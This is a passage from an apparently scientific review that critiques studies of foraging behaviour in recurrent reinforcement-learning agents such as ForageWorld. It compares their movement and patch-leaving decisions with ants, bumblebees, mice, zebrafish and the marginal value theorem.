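- health, food, drink and energy, whether the agent is asleep, and the timers that determine when it next loses a point of food, drink or energy
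- its true position and the position it reports
- the number of cows and predators in view, the distance to the nearest of each, and the light level
- the tools and iron it has, and how many predators it has killed

Each log entry records the hidden state alongside the agent's behaviour and surroundings at that moment, so researchers can analyse activity and behaviour together. For example, they can test whether the hidden state at step 2,000 predicts the agent's position at step 2,050, and check whether the agent was hungry or being chased at the time. The difference between the agent's true and reported positions is its position error, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call uncertainty and use as a variable in several analyses.

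The log does not list food patches, so the researchers identify patches and visits to them from the agent's recorded path. To analyse behaviour, they froze the weights and placed the agents in arenas that had not appeared in training.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues organise their methods in a table that pairs each question about an agent with ways to answer it. In slightly simplified wording, it reads:

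| Target | Question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What is the agent trying to achieve, and how does experience change this? | GLMs of its decisions, tests of learning within an episode, division of behaviour into phases |
| Memory span | How far back does its memory reach? | Decoding from the hidden state, removal of the memory module |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead does it plan? | Decoding of future positions, analysis of auxiliary losses |
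| Spatial structure | How does it move through the world? | Entropy of the positions it occupies, tracking of return visits, path analysis |
| Network capacity | Is the network too large or too small for the task? | Changes in network size, pruning, comparison of performance curves |
| Representations | What information does the hidden state contain? | Decoding, GLMs, profiles of how units respond to task variables |

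They intend the table as a toolkit for other tasks and agents. Most of its pairings are sensible, but the one for planning assumes that the agent plans, which successful decoding alone would not show. The table also leaves out dynamical analysis and interventions on the hidden state.

### Removing memory and shrinking the network

A task can limit what the agent sees and still be solvable without memory. In *ForagerSim*, Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) recreated the mazes of Memory Maze, a benchmark designed to test memory, but let agents collect the objects in any order. Memoryless policies easily solved even the largest maze. ForageWorld could have a similar shortcut, since cows appear on a visible type of terrain and an agent might survive by wandering until it sees that terrain.

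Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested this by replacing the GRU with a feedforward network. Performance fell sharply across five training runs, and the memoryless agents died much sooner. They often became trapped in loops, and an example path shows one circling a small area. This is expected, because a memoryless agent assigns the same probabilities to its actions whenever it sees the same thing. If those actions have once led it back to where it was, they are likely to do so again. It can escape only because its hunger and thirst change in the meantime and it chooses actions partly at random.

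The drop in performance alone could have causes other than memory, as in the walking tasks of Tao and colleagues, so the loops make the result more convincing. Still, removing recurrence shows only that some memory helps. An agent that remembered only its last 20 steps might escape most loops without knowing where any food patch is. To test how far back the agent needs to remember, researchers could keep the GRU, erase its hidden state at regular intervals, and measure how survival depends on the interval.

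A network with 64 units per layer did much worse than one with 512. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the task requires substantial capacity, which seems right, but the comparison does not show what the capacity is for. The smaller network has about 550,000 parameters, compared with 6.5 million for the larger one. By a rough count, the 512-unit GRU has only 1.6 million, so shrinking the GRU alone could not account for the difference, and the layer that processes the observation must have shrunk as well. The small agent may have done badly because it remembered less, extracted less from what it saw, or both. A 128-unit network also did less well when the researchers pruned it (removed most of its connections during training), whereas the 512-unit network performed as well pruned as unpruned.

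### Size, landmarks and the choice of agent

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Craftax restricted them to grids of 96 × 96 cells, so they could not test whether their results hold in larger arenas. They also could not log the exact locations of trees, rocks and lakes, which makes it hard to study navigation by landmarks. An agent that walks straight to a distant patch may be using a remembered position or following a row of trees that it passed on the way out, and the log lacks the data needed to tell which.

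Finally, they studied only PPO agents with largely the same components, because adding full logging to other designs would have taken considerable work. In their 2026 post, they state that the approach transfers readily to other recurrent architectures, but they present no results from any.

Newer simulators could ease the size limit. ForagerSim generates only the part of the world near the agent, which allows journeys of tens of kilometres. In tests by Musil and colleagues, trained agents searched for objects surprisingly well in simple layouts but did worse than a human player in larger or more complex ones. Strategies that work on a 96 × 96 grid may therefore fail in a much larger world.

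## Describing how agents move, explore and change during training

The simplest way to describe movement is to plot an agent's path on a map of the arena. A ForageWorld agent can live for tens of thousands of steps, so a plot of its whole life is hard to read. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore cut paths into consecutive stretches and plotted each one separately. In their 2026 post, they say that this segmentation and the length of the recordings helped them discover an exploration strategy they had not expected. Plots are useful for noticing patterns that nobody thought to measure. However, the published plots show only a few episodes, chosen as representative, so they don't establish how common a pattern is.

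### Measuring coverage and return visits

Occupancy entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it without giving a formula, but the usual definition is Shannon's. If the agent spends a fraction $p_i$ of its steps in cell $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An agent that spends eight steps in four cells, two in each, has an entropy of 2 bits. If it spends five of the eight steps in one cell and one in each of the other three, the entropy falls to 1.55 bits. If it never moves, the entropy is 0. An agent that divided its time equally among all 9,216 cells of ForageWorld would reach 13.2 bits.

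The entropy measure depends on how long the agent lives. An agent that dies after 1,000 steps has visited at most 1,000 cells, so its entropy can't exceed 10 bits however well it explores. Sleep also affects the measure. Trained agents slept on about 26% of their steps and can't move while asleep, so a few sleeping places can account for a quarter of an agent's time. Comparing agents over the same number of waking steps would remove both problems.

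Entropy also ignores the order of visits. Suppose one agent visits three places in the order A, A, B, B, C, C and another in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. Both sequences have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but only the second agent returns to places it has left. Tracking revisits to each patch captures this difference.

A return visit alone does not show that the agent remembered the patch. The memoryless agents described earlier often became trapped in loops, so they would also have high return counts. It would be stronger evidence if the agent started too far away to see the patch and took a short route back to it. For example, on a grid without diagonal moves, a patch 20 cells to the right and 10 cells up is at least 30 moves away. An agent that gets there in 36 has taken a path 1.2 times the minimum, which is hard to do by chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the return trips as direct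 but do not report a ratio like this.

### Dividing a path into movement states

*Identifying latent behavioural states in animal movement with M4* (Cullen, Poli and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical method for estimating unobserved behavioural states, such as feeding, travelling or resting, from animal tracking data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied bayesmove, a software package based on this work, to their agents' step sizes and turning angles over a moving window of seven steps.

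The window is necessary because a single step on a grid reveals little. In one step, the agent moves at most one cell and can turn only by multiples of 90 degrees. Over seven steps, an agent walking straight covers seven cells, while one circling a cow may end up where it began.

The analysis produced three states, which correspond to short-, mid- and long-range movement. Short-range movement tended to occur near food and included many of the agent's eating actions. Mid-range movement often occurred when predators were present, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the agent was evading or scanning for them.

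They then used conditional inference trees to find out which variables predict a change from one state to another. In this method, which the software package *ctree* (Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, 2015) implements, the analyst starts with a table of moments from the agent's life. Each row lists variables such as food level and the number of predators in view, along with whether the agent changed state. The algorithm then works as follows:

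1. It tests whether any variable is associated with the outcome, by comparing the association in the data with those that appear after random shuffling. If it finds no reliable association, it stops.
2. It selects the variable with the strongest association and splits the rows into two groups, for example food above 4 and food of 4 or less.
3. It repeats the procedure within each group.

The result is a tree of yes-or-no questions, and variables that produce important splits are good predictors. In ForageWorld, the main predictors were food level, the error in the agent's reported position, the presence of predators and the density of nearby cows.

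The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence for these predictors. Shuffling treats the rows as interchangeable, but successive moments in a path are closely related, and two seven-step windows that start one step apart share six steps. Some of the associations may also follow from the rules of the world. An agent has to stay close to a cow to eat it, so any agent that eats will make short movements near food, whether or not it has a distinct feeding mode. Running the same analysis on memoryless agents would show how much of the pattern comes from the task.

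### Widening loops, then direct trips

At the start of an episode, a trained agent walks in loops that begin and end at its starting point. The loops get larger and rotate around that point until they have covered most of the arena. After that, the agent mainly moves directly between food patches it has already found. It still explores a little and occasionally discovers a new patch or a shortcut. The agent gets no reward for exploring, so this pattern must have emerged because it helped the agent stay fed and alive, or as a side effect of something else in its training.

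The auxiliary position loss is one possible source of such a side effect, since it trains the network to report its position relative to the starting point. In their post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that this loss induces complex, animal-like behaviour. In their paper, however, they report that removing it had little effect on the agents' movement patterns. These statements are hard to reconcile. Counting loops in agents trained with and without the loss would help resolve the conflict.

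The arena's geometry may also explain part of the pattern. The agent starts at the centre, and even a random walk spreads outwards from its starting point over time. Later in the episode, agents still return to the start periodically. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest they may do so to reorient themselves, but a direct trip between patches on opposite sides of the arena also passes near the centre. Neither random spreading nor trips between patches would account well for the early loops, in which the agent repeatedly returns to the start before it has many patches to travel between. Moving the starting point towards a corner would show whether the loops and later returns depend on where the agent began or on the centre of the arena.

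### Changes during training

Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied the same measures to agents at successive stages of training to see how this behaviour develops. Agents early in training stayed near the starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". Cows wander, so one will sometimes come to an agent that waits.

Several measures changed abruptly around iteration 20,000 of PPO, after about 1.3 billion steps, or 44% of the way through training. Agents travelled farther, both in early exploration and in later return trips. They balanced food against water more strategically and made tools much more often. Their defence against predators began to improve gradually.

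The researchers logged the agents only every 2,048 iterations, so a change that looks instantaneous on their plots could have taken up to 134 million steps. The measures are also related, since an agent that lives longer has more time to travel far and make tools. But longer survival can't fully explain the changes, because the distance travelled during early exploration also increased.

The interpretation is complicated further by the table of settings, which lists pruning as starting at iteration 20,000, exactly when behaviour shifted. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they chose this point because the baseline agent was performing reasonably well by then, which suggests that competence came first. Pruning also had little effect on performance. Still, a plot of the timeline for unpruned agents alone would rule out pruning as a contributor to the shift.

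As training went on, the agents also chose actions less randomly (the entropy of the policy fell), even though they came to travel more widely. Their exploration was therefore not simply a result of random action choices.

A reward curve shows how quickly an agent improves, but not whether the improvement came from finding more food, avoiding predators or sleeping in safer places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested whether a sharp rise in tool-making meant that agents were surviving by fighting. They trained agents that could not damage predators and found that these agents moved in similar ways to normal agents and survived about as long. This indicates that normal agents mainly rely on evasion.

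### Agents that see only ahead

The standard agent sees as far behind it as in front. In one variant, Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the rows of the window behind the agent, leaving roughly half the view. This is closer to the vision of many animals, and the agent has to turn to see what is behind it.

The forward-looking agents learned faster at first, perhaps because they had fewer inputs to process. They began to travel long distances earlier in training than the standard agents, and their exploratory paths were often denser and more localised. An agent with a narrow view has to pass closer to a place or face towards it to see what is there, which may explain the denser paths.

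Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the final performance of these agents hides major differences in behaviour. That is plausible, but their behavioural data for the variant cover only early and middle training, so the differences may have shrunk by the time the reward curves levelled off.

### Ants that search and bumblebees that explore

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the agents' loops with published paths of desert ants and bumblebees and describe the resemblance as qualitative. They judge it by eye, without computing any statistic for both the agents and the animals.

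A desert ant returns from a foraging trip by path integration. If the nest isn't where it expects, it begins a widening search, looping out in a new direction each time and returning to where the search began. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, tested whether the size of the search depends on how far the ant has travelled. They trained 154 ants to visit a feeder 5, 10 or 20 metres from the nest, then caught them there and released them in an unfamiliar area. They defined the centre of each search as the half-metre square with the densest path, and measured the extent of the search over its first 40 metres. The median distance between the search centre and where the nest should have been was 2.0, 3.0 and 4.3 metres for the three feeder distances. The ants also searched a larger area after longer trips,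 as would be expected if their position estimate had become less reliable.

The ant's loops serve a different purpose from the agent's. The ant repeatedly checks the area near the centre of its search because the nest is most likely to be there. A ForageWorld agent has no nest and is not searching for anything lost at its starting point. An agent that reaches a remembered patch and finds no food would be a closer parallel to the ant. If the agent searched more widely after a longer trip, or when the error in its reported position was larger, that would be evidence that it accounts for its own uncertainty.

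Bumblebees on their first flights are a better match because they are exploring unfamiliar surroundings. In *The Ontogeny of Bumblebee Flight Trajectories*, Osborne, Smith and colleagues (2013) fitted bees with small transponders and tracked their positions by radar every three seconds. They recorded 28 complete flights: 14 by bees on their first trip, 6 by bees on their second or third, and 8 by experienced foragers. First flights had a median of three loops, defined as trips away from the colony and back without landing. Experienced foragers usually made a single trip out and back. Bees reached a median maximum distance of 33 metres from the nest on first flights, compared with 291 metres for experienced bees. Experienced bees also flew in a narrower range of directions, with the middle half of their bearings covering 38 degrees, compared with 93 degrees on first flights.

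These results resemble the agents' change from loops to direct trips, although the bees changed over several flights and the agents change within one episode. But the comparison has weaknesses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' loops as spiralling outwards, whereas Osborne and colleagues found no spiral searches. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also present the bee paths as first, second and third departures from the nest. Osborne and colleagues tracked each bee only once, so those paths must come from different bees and can't show how one individual's flights developed. *Life-Long Radar Tracking of Bumblebees* (2016) points out that earlier studies of this kind could not establish whether bees change from exploring to foraging gradually or suddenly.

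### Mice in a labyrinth

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) for the switch from exploring to revisiting. In that study, each of 20 mice could enter a dark maze from its home cage for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water to the ten mice that were thirsty. After about ten rewards, these mice could often make all six turns from the entrance to the water correctly.

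The thirsty mice shifted away from exploring less than the comparison with the agents implies. Over the night, exploration fell only from 92% to 75% of their time in the maze. They also did not widen their trips gradually. Rosenberg and colleagues had expected them to practise short trips home before longer ones, but most mice reached a dead end before returning home for the first time. The agents' widening loops therefore resemble the behaviour of insects but not of these mice.

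Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether learning was sudden by fitting a step function to the rate at which each thirsty mouse took long, direct paths to the water. They found clear jumps in at least five of the ten mice. In one mouse, the rate increased fivefold after 2,070 seconds in the maze. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their agents' switch to revisiting as rapid. The same test could be applied to these agents' direct trips between patches.

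The mouse study also provides a measure of exploration that takes repeat visits into account. If a mouse makes $N_{32}$ visits to dead ends before it has seen half of the 64, its efficiency is

$$E = \frac{32}{N_{32}}$$

The mice's exploration efficiency averaged 0.39, where 1 would mean never repeating a visit. A simulated random walker scored 0.23. Rosenberg and colleagues then gave simulated walkers four turning biases measured from the mice, such as a tendency to alternate left and right turns. These walkers remembered only their last move, yet they were about 87% as efficient as the mice.

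Broad coverage of the arena in ForageWorld can suggest that an agent uses spatial memory even when simple turning rules produce most of that coverage. To test this, researchers could simulate a walker with the same turning statistics as a trained agent and measure how much of the arena it covers. Only the additional area covered by the agent would need another explanation.

Exploring well and learning a route may also depend on different mechanisms. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) found that mice lacking both structures could still learn a complex route within hours. Their main deficit was a delay in learning caused by inefficient exploration. This is a good reason to score exploration and route learning separately in agents as well.

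### Making the comparison quantitative

A quantitative comparison of agents and animals would start by applying the same definitions to both. Osborne and colleagues' loop counts, distances and ranges of bearings can be calculated from the ForageWorld log. The analysis should cover every episode from several independently trained agents, and distances would need a common scale, such as multiples of the agent's or animal's visual range.

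Some statistics would not transfer well to ForageWorld. Osborne and colleagues found that bumblebee loop lengths followed a power law between about 10 and 120 metres, so long loops were more common than an exponential distribution would predict. A ForageWorld agent sees about 5 cells in each direction and starts 48 cells from the nearest edge. This leaves little more than a tenfold range of loop lengths, which is probably too narrow to distinguish a power law from an exponential convincingly.

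Researchers can compare direct trips by their straightness and by how closely an individual repeats its own route. *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees* (2017) reports that flights between known feeders became straighter and more repeatable with experience.

Different strategies could produce closely matching statistics, so the environment has to be one where rival strategies lead to different paths. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes a maze designed by computer to best separate mice that head in the direction of the goal from mice that use knowledge of the maze's layout. The most direct comparison would put animals and agents in the same task, as Schneider (2025) proposes for mice and AI systems in *Uncovering behavioral strategies*.

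### Virtual zebrafish

Malik, Singh and colleagues (2025) come closer to a quantitative comparison in *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents*. Zebrafish larvae hunt in short bursts of swimming called bouts, and they rotate their eyes inwards when pursuing prey, which enlarges the area that both eyes can see. The researchers built a simulated larva to find out which constraints on sensing, movement and energy make this way of hunting worthwhile.

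The larva swims in a circular arena 33 to 100 millimetres across, among prey that move at random. Each eye covers 163 degrees and detects objects up to 10 millimetres away, but the agent receives distance information only where the two fields overlap. In each bout of 125 milliseconds, it chooses a forward speed, a turning speed and an eye angle. The faster it swims forward, the less it can turn. Catching prey earns a reward of 10, while fast swimming, fast turning and inward eye rotation all have small costs. For a forward speed $v$ in millimetres per second, the cost per bout is

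$$C_{\text{speed}} = 0.01 \times \max(0,\ v - 1.5)$$

At the top speed of 5, a bout costs 0.035, so one catch pays for about 285 such bouts.

Malik and colleagues trained recurrent networks with PPO for 4 million steps. Each of the last bouts before a catch roughly halved the angle between the agent's heading and the prey and reduced the distance to the prey by about 15%. Real larvae also halve the angle with each bout. The agents turned their eyes inwards when prey came within range and relaxed them after eating.

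The halving of the angle is the more impressive result because the researchers did not specify it. They did build in an advantage for rotating the eyes inwards, since the agent can sense distance only where its visual fields overlap. They also fitted the chance of a successful strike to data from real larvae, which rewards the agent for aligning itself with its prey.

To test how the constraints affect behaviour, Malik and colleagues varied one cost at a time and trained eight agents for each setting. Raising the cost of eye rotation made the agents use it more selectively, so the difference in eye angle between hunting and other times became larger and more consistent. A higher cost for fast swimming made their speeds more varied during exploration, as they saved fast bouts for when they needed them. A higher cost for turning made them rely more on their eyes.

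Malik and colleagues conclude that two-eyed sensing, the link between speed and turning, and modest energy penalties are minimal yet sufficient for fish-like hunting. Their experiments give better evidence that these features are enough than that all three are needed. For example, the team reports no results from agents trained without the link between speed and turning, so it has not shown that the link is needed. Limiting how far the eyes could rotate reduced hunting success only mildly.

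Their detailed analysis also uses only the best of ten trained agents. Across 21 agents trained with the standard settings, those that caught more prey also had more fish-like eye movements, so choosing the best hunter tends to select an agent whose eye movements are more fish-like than average.

As in ForageWorld, the researchers grouped movements into types, here using speed and turning over eight bouts. They show five types, although the score they used to choose the number was highest for four. The boundaries between types depend partly on the analyst's choices, so a finding about them is more convincing if it holds for several numbers of types. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report their analysis only for three types.

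## Modelling which food patch an agent chooses and when it leaves

A map of an agent's path shows that it returned to a food patch, but not why it chose that patch over the others it knew. Researchers can investigate this by modelling each return as a choice, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did in ForageWorld. A forager also has to decide when to leave a patch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not model leaving times, but two other groups have compared trained agents' leaving times with the best time to leave in simpler worlds, where it is known.

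### Which patch an agent returns to

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, to 7,978 revisit decisions by five trained agents. They dated each decision 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch. The model estimates the probability $p$ that the agent chose a given patch from the agent's history there:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + a_k + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_7 x_7$$

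The seven $x$ variables describe that history, and each coefficient $\beta$ is the weight of one variable. The term $a_k$ gives agent $k$ its own baseline. These are the fitted coefficients:

| Variable | Coefficient | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency of the last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 | < 0.001 |
| Cows seen | 0.531 | 1.70 | < 0.001 |
| Error in the agent's reported position | 0.095 | 1.10 | < 0.001 |
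| Rate of meeting predators | −0.093 | 0.91 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.94 | 0.032 |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.809 |

The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, $p/(1-p)$. Raising a variable by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, the odds ratio. For recency this is $e^{-0.598} = 0.55$, and for cows seen it is $e^{0.531} = 1.70$. If an agent would otherwise choose a patch half the time, a recency value one unit higher lowers that probability to 35%, while a cow count one unit higher raises it to 63%.

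The published table gives no units, but one unit of each variable is probably one standard deviation. The standard errors of the seven coefficients all lie between 0.025 and 0.033, about what we would expect if the researchers had rescaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1.

The meaning of the recency coefficient's sign depends on how the variable is coded. If the variable counts the steps since the agent last visited a patch, a negative coefficient means that agents prefer recently visited patches. If higher values mean more recent visits, a negative coefficient means that agents prefer patches they haven't visited for a long time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a preference for recently visited patches, so their variable must count the steps since the last visit.

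In their 2026 post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that agents may prefer recent patches because they have a clearer memory trace of them. They interpret the whole set of coefficients as evidence that agents weigh several goals at once, returning to places where they saw many cows and avoiding places where they met predators or have already eaten a lot. They add that an agent tracks these variables over hundreds or thousands of steps. The regression is much weaker evidence for this tracking, because the researchers calculated the variables from the log, and a variable can predict where an agent goes without being in its memory.

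### Other explanations for the coefficients

The model leaves most of the variation in the agents' choices unexplained. Its Cox–Snell pseudo-$R^2$ is 0.12. This statistic compares the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the fitted model with the log-likelihood $\ell_0$ of a model that has no predictors:

$$R^2 = 1 - e^{2(\ell_0 - \ell)/n}$$

With $\ell = -5{,}019.4$ and $n = 7{,}978$, the reported pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.12 implies that $\ell_0$ is about −5,530. A model that assigned a probability of one half to every row would get the same log-likelihood, so the rows must divide about evenly into patches that the agent chose and patches that it did not. The 7,978 decisions may be about 4,000 choices, each paired with one rejected patch. With an even split, this pseudo-$R^2$ can't exceed 0.75 even if every prediction is perfect, so 0.12 is slightly better than it looks. Even so, the geometric mean of the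 probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

A more serious problem is that the model leaves out distance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list proximity among the factors that guide revisits, but none of the seven variables measures how far away a patch is. Recency may be a proxy for distance. Suppose patches A, B and C lie in a row, 30 cells apart, and an agent visits them in that order. When it leaves C, B is both the nearest other patch and the one it visited most recently before C. An agent that always walks to the nearest known patch would choose B, but in the regression this would look like a preference for recency.

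Nearness would also explain why agents return so soon to patches that refill slowly. All else being equal, a forager should prefer a patch it has left alone for longer, but it might still choose a half-empty patch 15 steps away over a full one 80 steps away.

The researchers dated each choice to 50 steps before the agent ate, which makes this problem worse. An agent moves at most one cell per step, so the patch where it ate was at most 50 moves away, although two points in the arena can be 190 moves apart. Unless the researchers excluded unreachable patches from the alternatives, the chosen patches were nearer than the rejected ones by construction. The agent may also have already been in the patch 50 steps before it ate there, since trained agents ate about once every 95 steps on average and probably more often while in a patch. In that case, it may not have been choosing between patches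 at all, and the patch counted as chosen was the one it had visited most recently.

The estimated effect of cow numbers may also partly reflect how choices are counted. A visit counts as a choice only if the agent eats, and an agent is more likely to eat where there are many cows. An agent that wandered at random would therefore also appear to prefer patches with many cows. Fitting the same model to the memoryless agents would show how much of the coefficient comes from this counting rule.

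Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that agents mildly preferred patches with longer dwell times, meaning patches where they had spent more time on earlier visits. But the coefficient is negative, which means that agents were slightly less likely to return to such patches. Either the description is wrong or the researchers coded the variable in reverse. The effect is small, with an odds ratio of 0.94.

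Position error is the hardest of the variables to interpret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat it as the agent's uncertainty and suggest that agents may visit patches with high error to reduce it. But the agent never observes its true position, so it could be badly wrong without any internal sign of uncertainty. The researchers also divide the error by distance from the starting point when they plot it over training, which suggests that the error may grow with that distance. A preference for patches with high error could then be a preference for patches far from the centre of the arena.

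Simmons-Edler and colleagues say in their post that this preference appeared only in some runs. The published model can't show which ones, because all five agents share one coefficient. The term $a_k$ changes only an agent's baseline, and the baselines are all close to zero because about half of the rows are choices.

The standard errors are calculated as if the rows were independent, although each patch and each episode contributes many rows. Standard errors that accounted for this would probably be larger, which could make the coefficients for dwell time and eating rate non-significant. The coefficients for recency and cows seen are 21 and 17 standard errors from zero, so they would almost certainly remain significant. The researchers also checked variance inflation factors, which measure how well each variable can be predicted from the others, and found no excessive overlap. This check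 can't detect a variable that is missing from the model, such as distance.

### What a better choice model would include

A conditional logit model suits this problem better because it compares all the patches an agent knows at the moment of choice. If $x_i$ lists the properties of patch $i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}$$

where the sum covers every known patch. If three patches have scores $\beta \cdot x$ of 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%.

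The most important addition to the model is walking distance, measured around obstacles as far as the log allows. The model should also include the number of cows the agent last saw at each patch and the time since that sighting, because an average over all visits gives little information about how many are there now. The analysis should date each choice to when the agent leaves its previous patch and count every arrival, whether or not the agent eats.

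The model should also include the agent's own needs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no effect of drinking rate and concluded that agents have no preference for patches near water. But their estimate averages over times when the agent is thirsty and times when it isn't. It could be close to zero even if agents favour water when their drink level is low and ignore it otherwise. Thirst can't enter the conditional logit by itself because it is the same for every patch on offer, so it has to be multiplied by a property of the patch, such as how often the agent has drunk there. A positive coefficient on that product would be direct evidence that the agent trades one need against another, which the published model does not test.

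Finally, the researchers should fit the model on some episodes, test it on others, and compare its predictions with those of a simple rule, "go to the nearest known patch". If the model's seven history variables predict choices no better than this rule, the researchers have little reason to say that the agent weighs them.

### The best time to leave a patch

A foraging animal gets less and less from a patch as it eats. Leaving too early wastes food that was easy to get, while staying too long means eating more slowly than it could elsewhere. Eric Charnov published the standard solution, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2019) derives it for patches that deplete exponentially.

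Suppose, for simplicity, that all patches are alike and that a forager spends $T$ steps in each one and $\tau$ steps travelling to the next. If the reward at time $t$ in a patch is $r(t)$, one visit yields

$$G(T) = \int_0^T r(t)\,dt$$

and the average reward per step over the whole cycle is

$$R(T) = \frac{G(T)}{T + \tau}$$

To find the stay that maximises this average, set its derivative to zero:

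$$\frac{r(T)\,(T+\tau) - G(T)}{(T+\tau)^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(T^*) = \frac{G(T^*)}{T^* + \tau}$$

The left side of the result is the current reward rate in the patch, and the right side is the average rate across the whole environment. The forager should leave when the patch's rate falls to the average. Until then, each extra step in the patch yields more than the average and raises it, while later steps lower it. Davidson and El Hady also include a constant energy use per step, but it cancels out when foraging and travelling use the same amount.

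As an example, take a reward of $r(n) = \frac{1}{30}e^{-0.01n}$ on step $n$ and a journey of 58 steps. Then $G(T) = \frac{100}{30}(1 - e^{-0.01T})$, and the condition simplifies to

$$e^{0.01T} = 1 + 0.01\,(T + 58)$$

The forager should leave the patch after about 91 steps. By then the reward has fallen to 40% of its starting value, or 0.0134 per step, which equals the average over the full cycle of 149 steps. If the journey between patches were longer, this average would be lower, and the forager should stay longer in each patch.

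Leaving a patch at the wrong time reduces reward only slightly. A forager that stayed for 122 steps instead of 91 would lose only about 2% of its average reward, and one that left after 60 would lose about 5%. Two agents could therefore have almost identical reward curves but very different leaving times. For the same reason, reward gives a learning algorithm only a weak signal for correcting small errors in leaving time.

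### Trained agents compared with the optimum

This example uses the reward function and approximate travel time from *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, by Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022). They trained 12 model-free agents, each with a 256-unit LSTM, in a flat three-dimensional world 32 metres square. The world contained two patches, each a half-sphere 4 metres across. An agent earned reward while inside a patch, and entering one patch immediately restored the other to full value. Each patch turned from white to black as its reward rate fell, so the agent could see the current rate. The agent sensed its surroundings with simulated laser rays that returned the type, colour and distance of whatever they hit.

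In training, the distance between patches varied from one episode to the next. Wispinski and colleagues then tested each agent for 50 episodes at each of four patch distances, from 6 to 12 metres. On average, the agents travelled for 57.7 steps and left a patch after 121.7. They stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, which is a change in the direction the theorem predicts. An agent could measure the distance to the other patch whenever a ray hit that patch, so it could adapt without remembering the last journey.

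The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem prescribes, whereas subtracting 91 from 121.7 gives about 31. The figures differ because Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time from the average reward each agent actually earned, not the highest average it could have earned. An agent that forages inefficiently earns less per step, so the reward from its patch takes longer to fall to that average. The calculated leaving time is therefore the same as or later than the true optimum, which makes the measured overstaying smaller.

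Much of the overstaying makes sense given what the agents learned to maximise. The theorem counts all future rewards equally, whereas the agents discounted later ones. Let $V$ be the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Leaving now is worth $\gamma^\tau V$, because the agent first has to travel for $\tau$ steps. Staying one more step earns $r(T)$ but delays that value by a step, which costs $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\tau V$. The agent should leave when the two are equal:

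$$r(T^*) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^\tau V$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary theorem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in ForageWorld, the best stay in the example lengthens from 91 steps to about 118.

Wispinski and colleagues used simulation to account for discounting. They compared leaving a patch immediately with staying one more step, each followed by 5,000 steps of regular foraging, and found the time at which both gave the same discounted return. On average, the agents left only 0.9 steps later than this time, with a standard error of 2.8. The researchers trained three agents at each of four discount factors. Agents with a factor closer to 1 left closer to the time predicted by the undiscounted theorem, and their overstaying relative to that prediction fell by about 2.8 steps for each 0.001 increase in the factor.

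The agents stayed significantly too long at 6 and 8 metres and left significantly too early at 12. These errors largely cancelled out, so the average of 0.9 makes the agents look more accurate than they were. They lengthened their stays as the distance grew, but not by enough. They were close to optimal on average over this range of distances, although the error could be larger outside it.

### Activity that ramps up before departure

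One possible mechanism for deciding when to leave is evidence accumulation. A quantity inside the forager builds up over time, and the forager leaves when it reaches a threshold. Davidson and El Hady write this as

$$dx = (\alpha - r(t))\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The decision variable $x$ starts at zero when the forager enters a patch. A constant drift $\alpha$ pushes it up, food pushes it down, and the last term adds random noise. If $\alpha$ equals the initial reward rate, $x$ rises slowly at first and faster as the patch empties. Such a forager stays longer if $x$ climbs less steeply or if the threshold is further away.

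Neural recordings from monkeys provide evidence for such a process. Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011), in *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, recorded from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while macaques decided whether to stay in a simulated patch. Neurons fired at each decision to stay, and for any given travel time the monkeys left when this response reached a fixed threshold. According to the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the response reached the threshold soonest when the monkeys left earliest. When travel took longer, the response grew more slowly and the threshold was higher.

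Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in one trained agent. They recorded its LSTM during 3,790 patch visits and sorted the visits at each distance into four groups, from the earliest departures to the latest. The reward declined in the same way on every visit, so differences in reward could not explain why the agent left sooner on some visits than on others.

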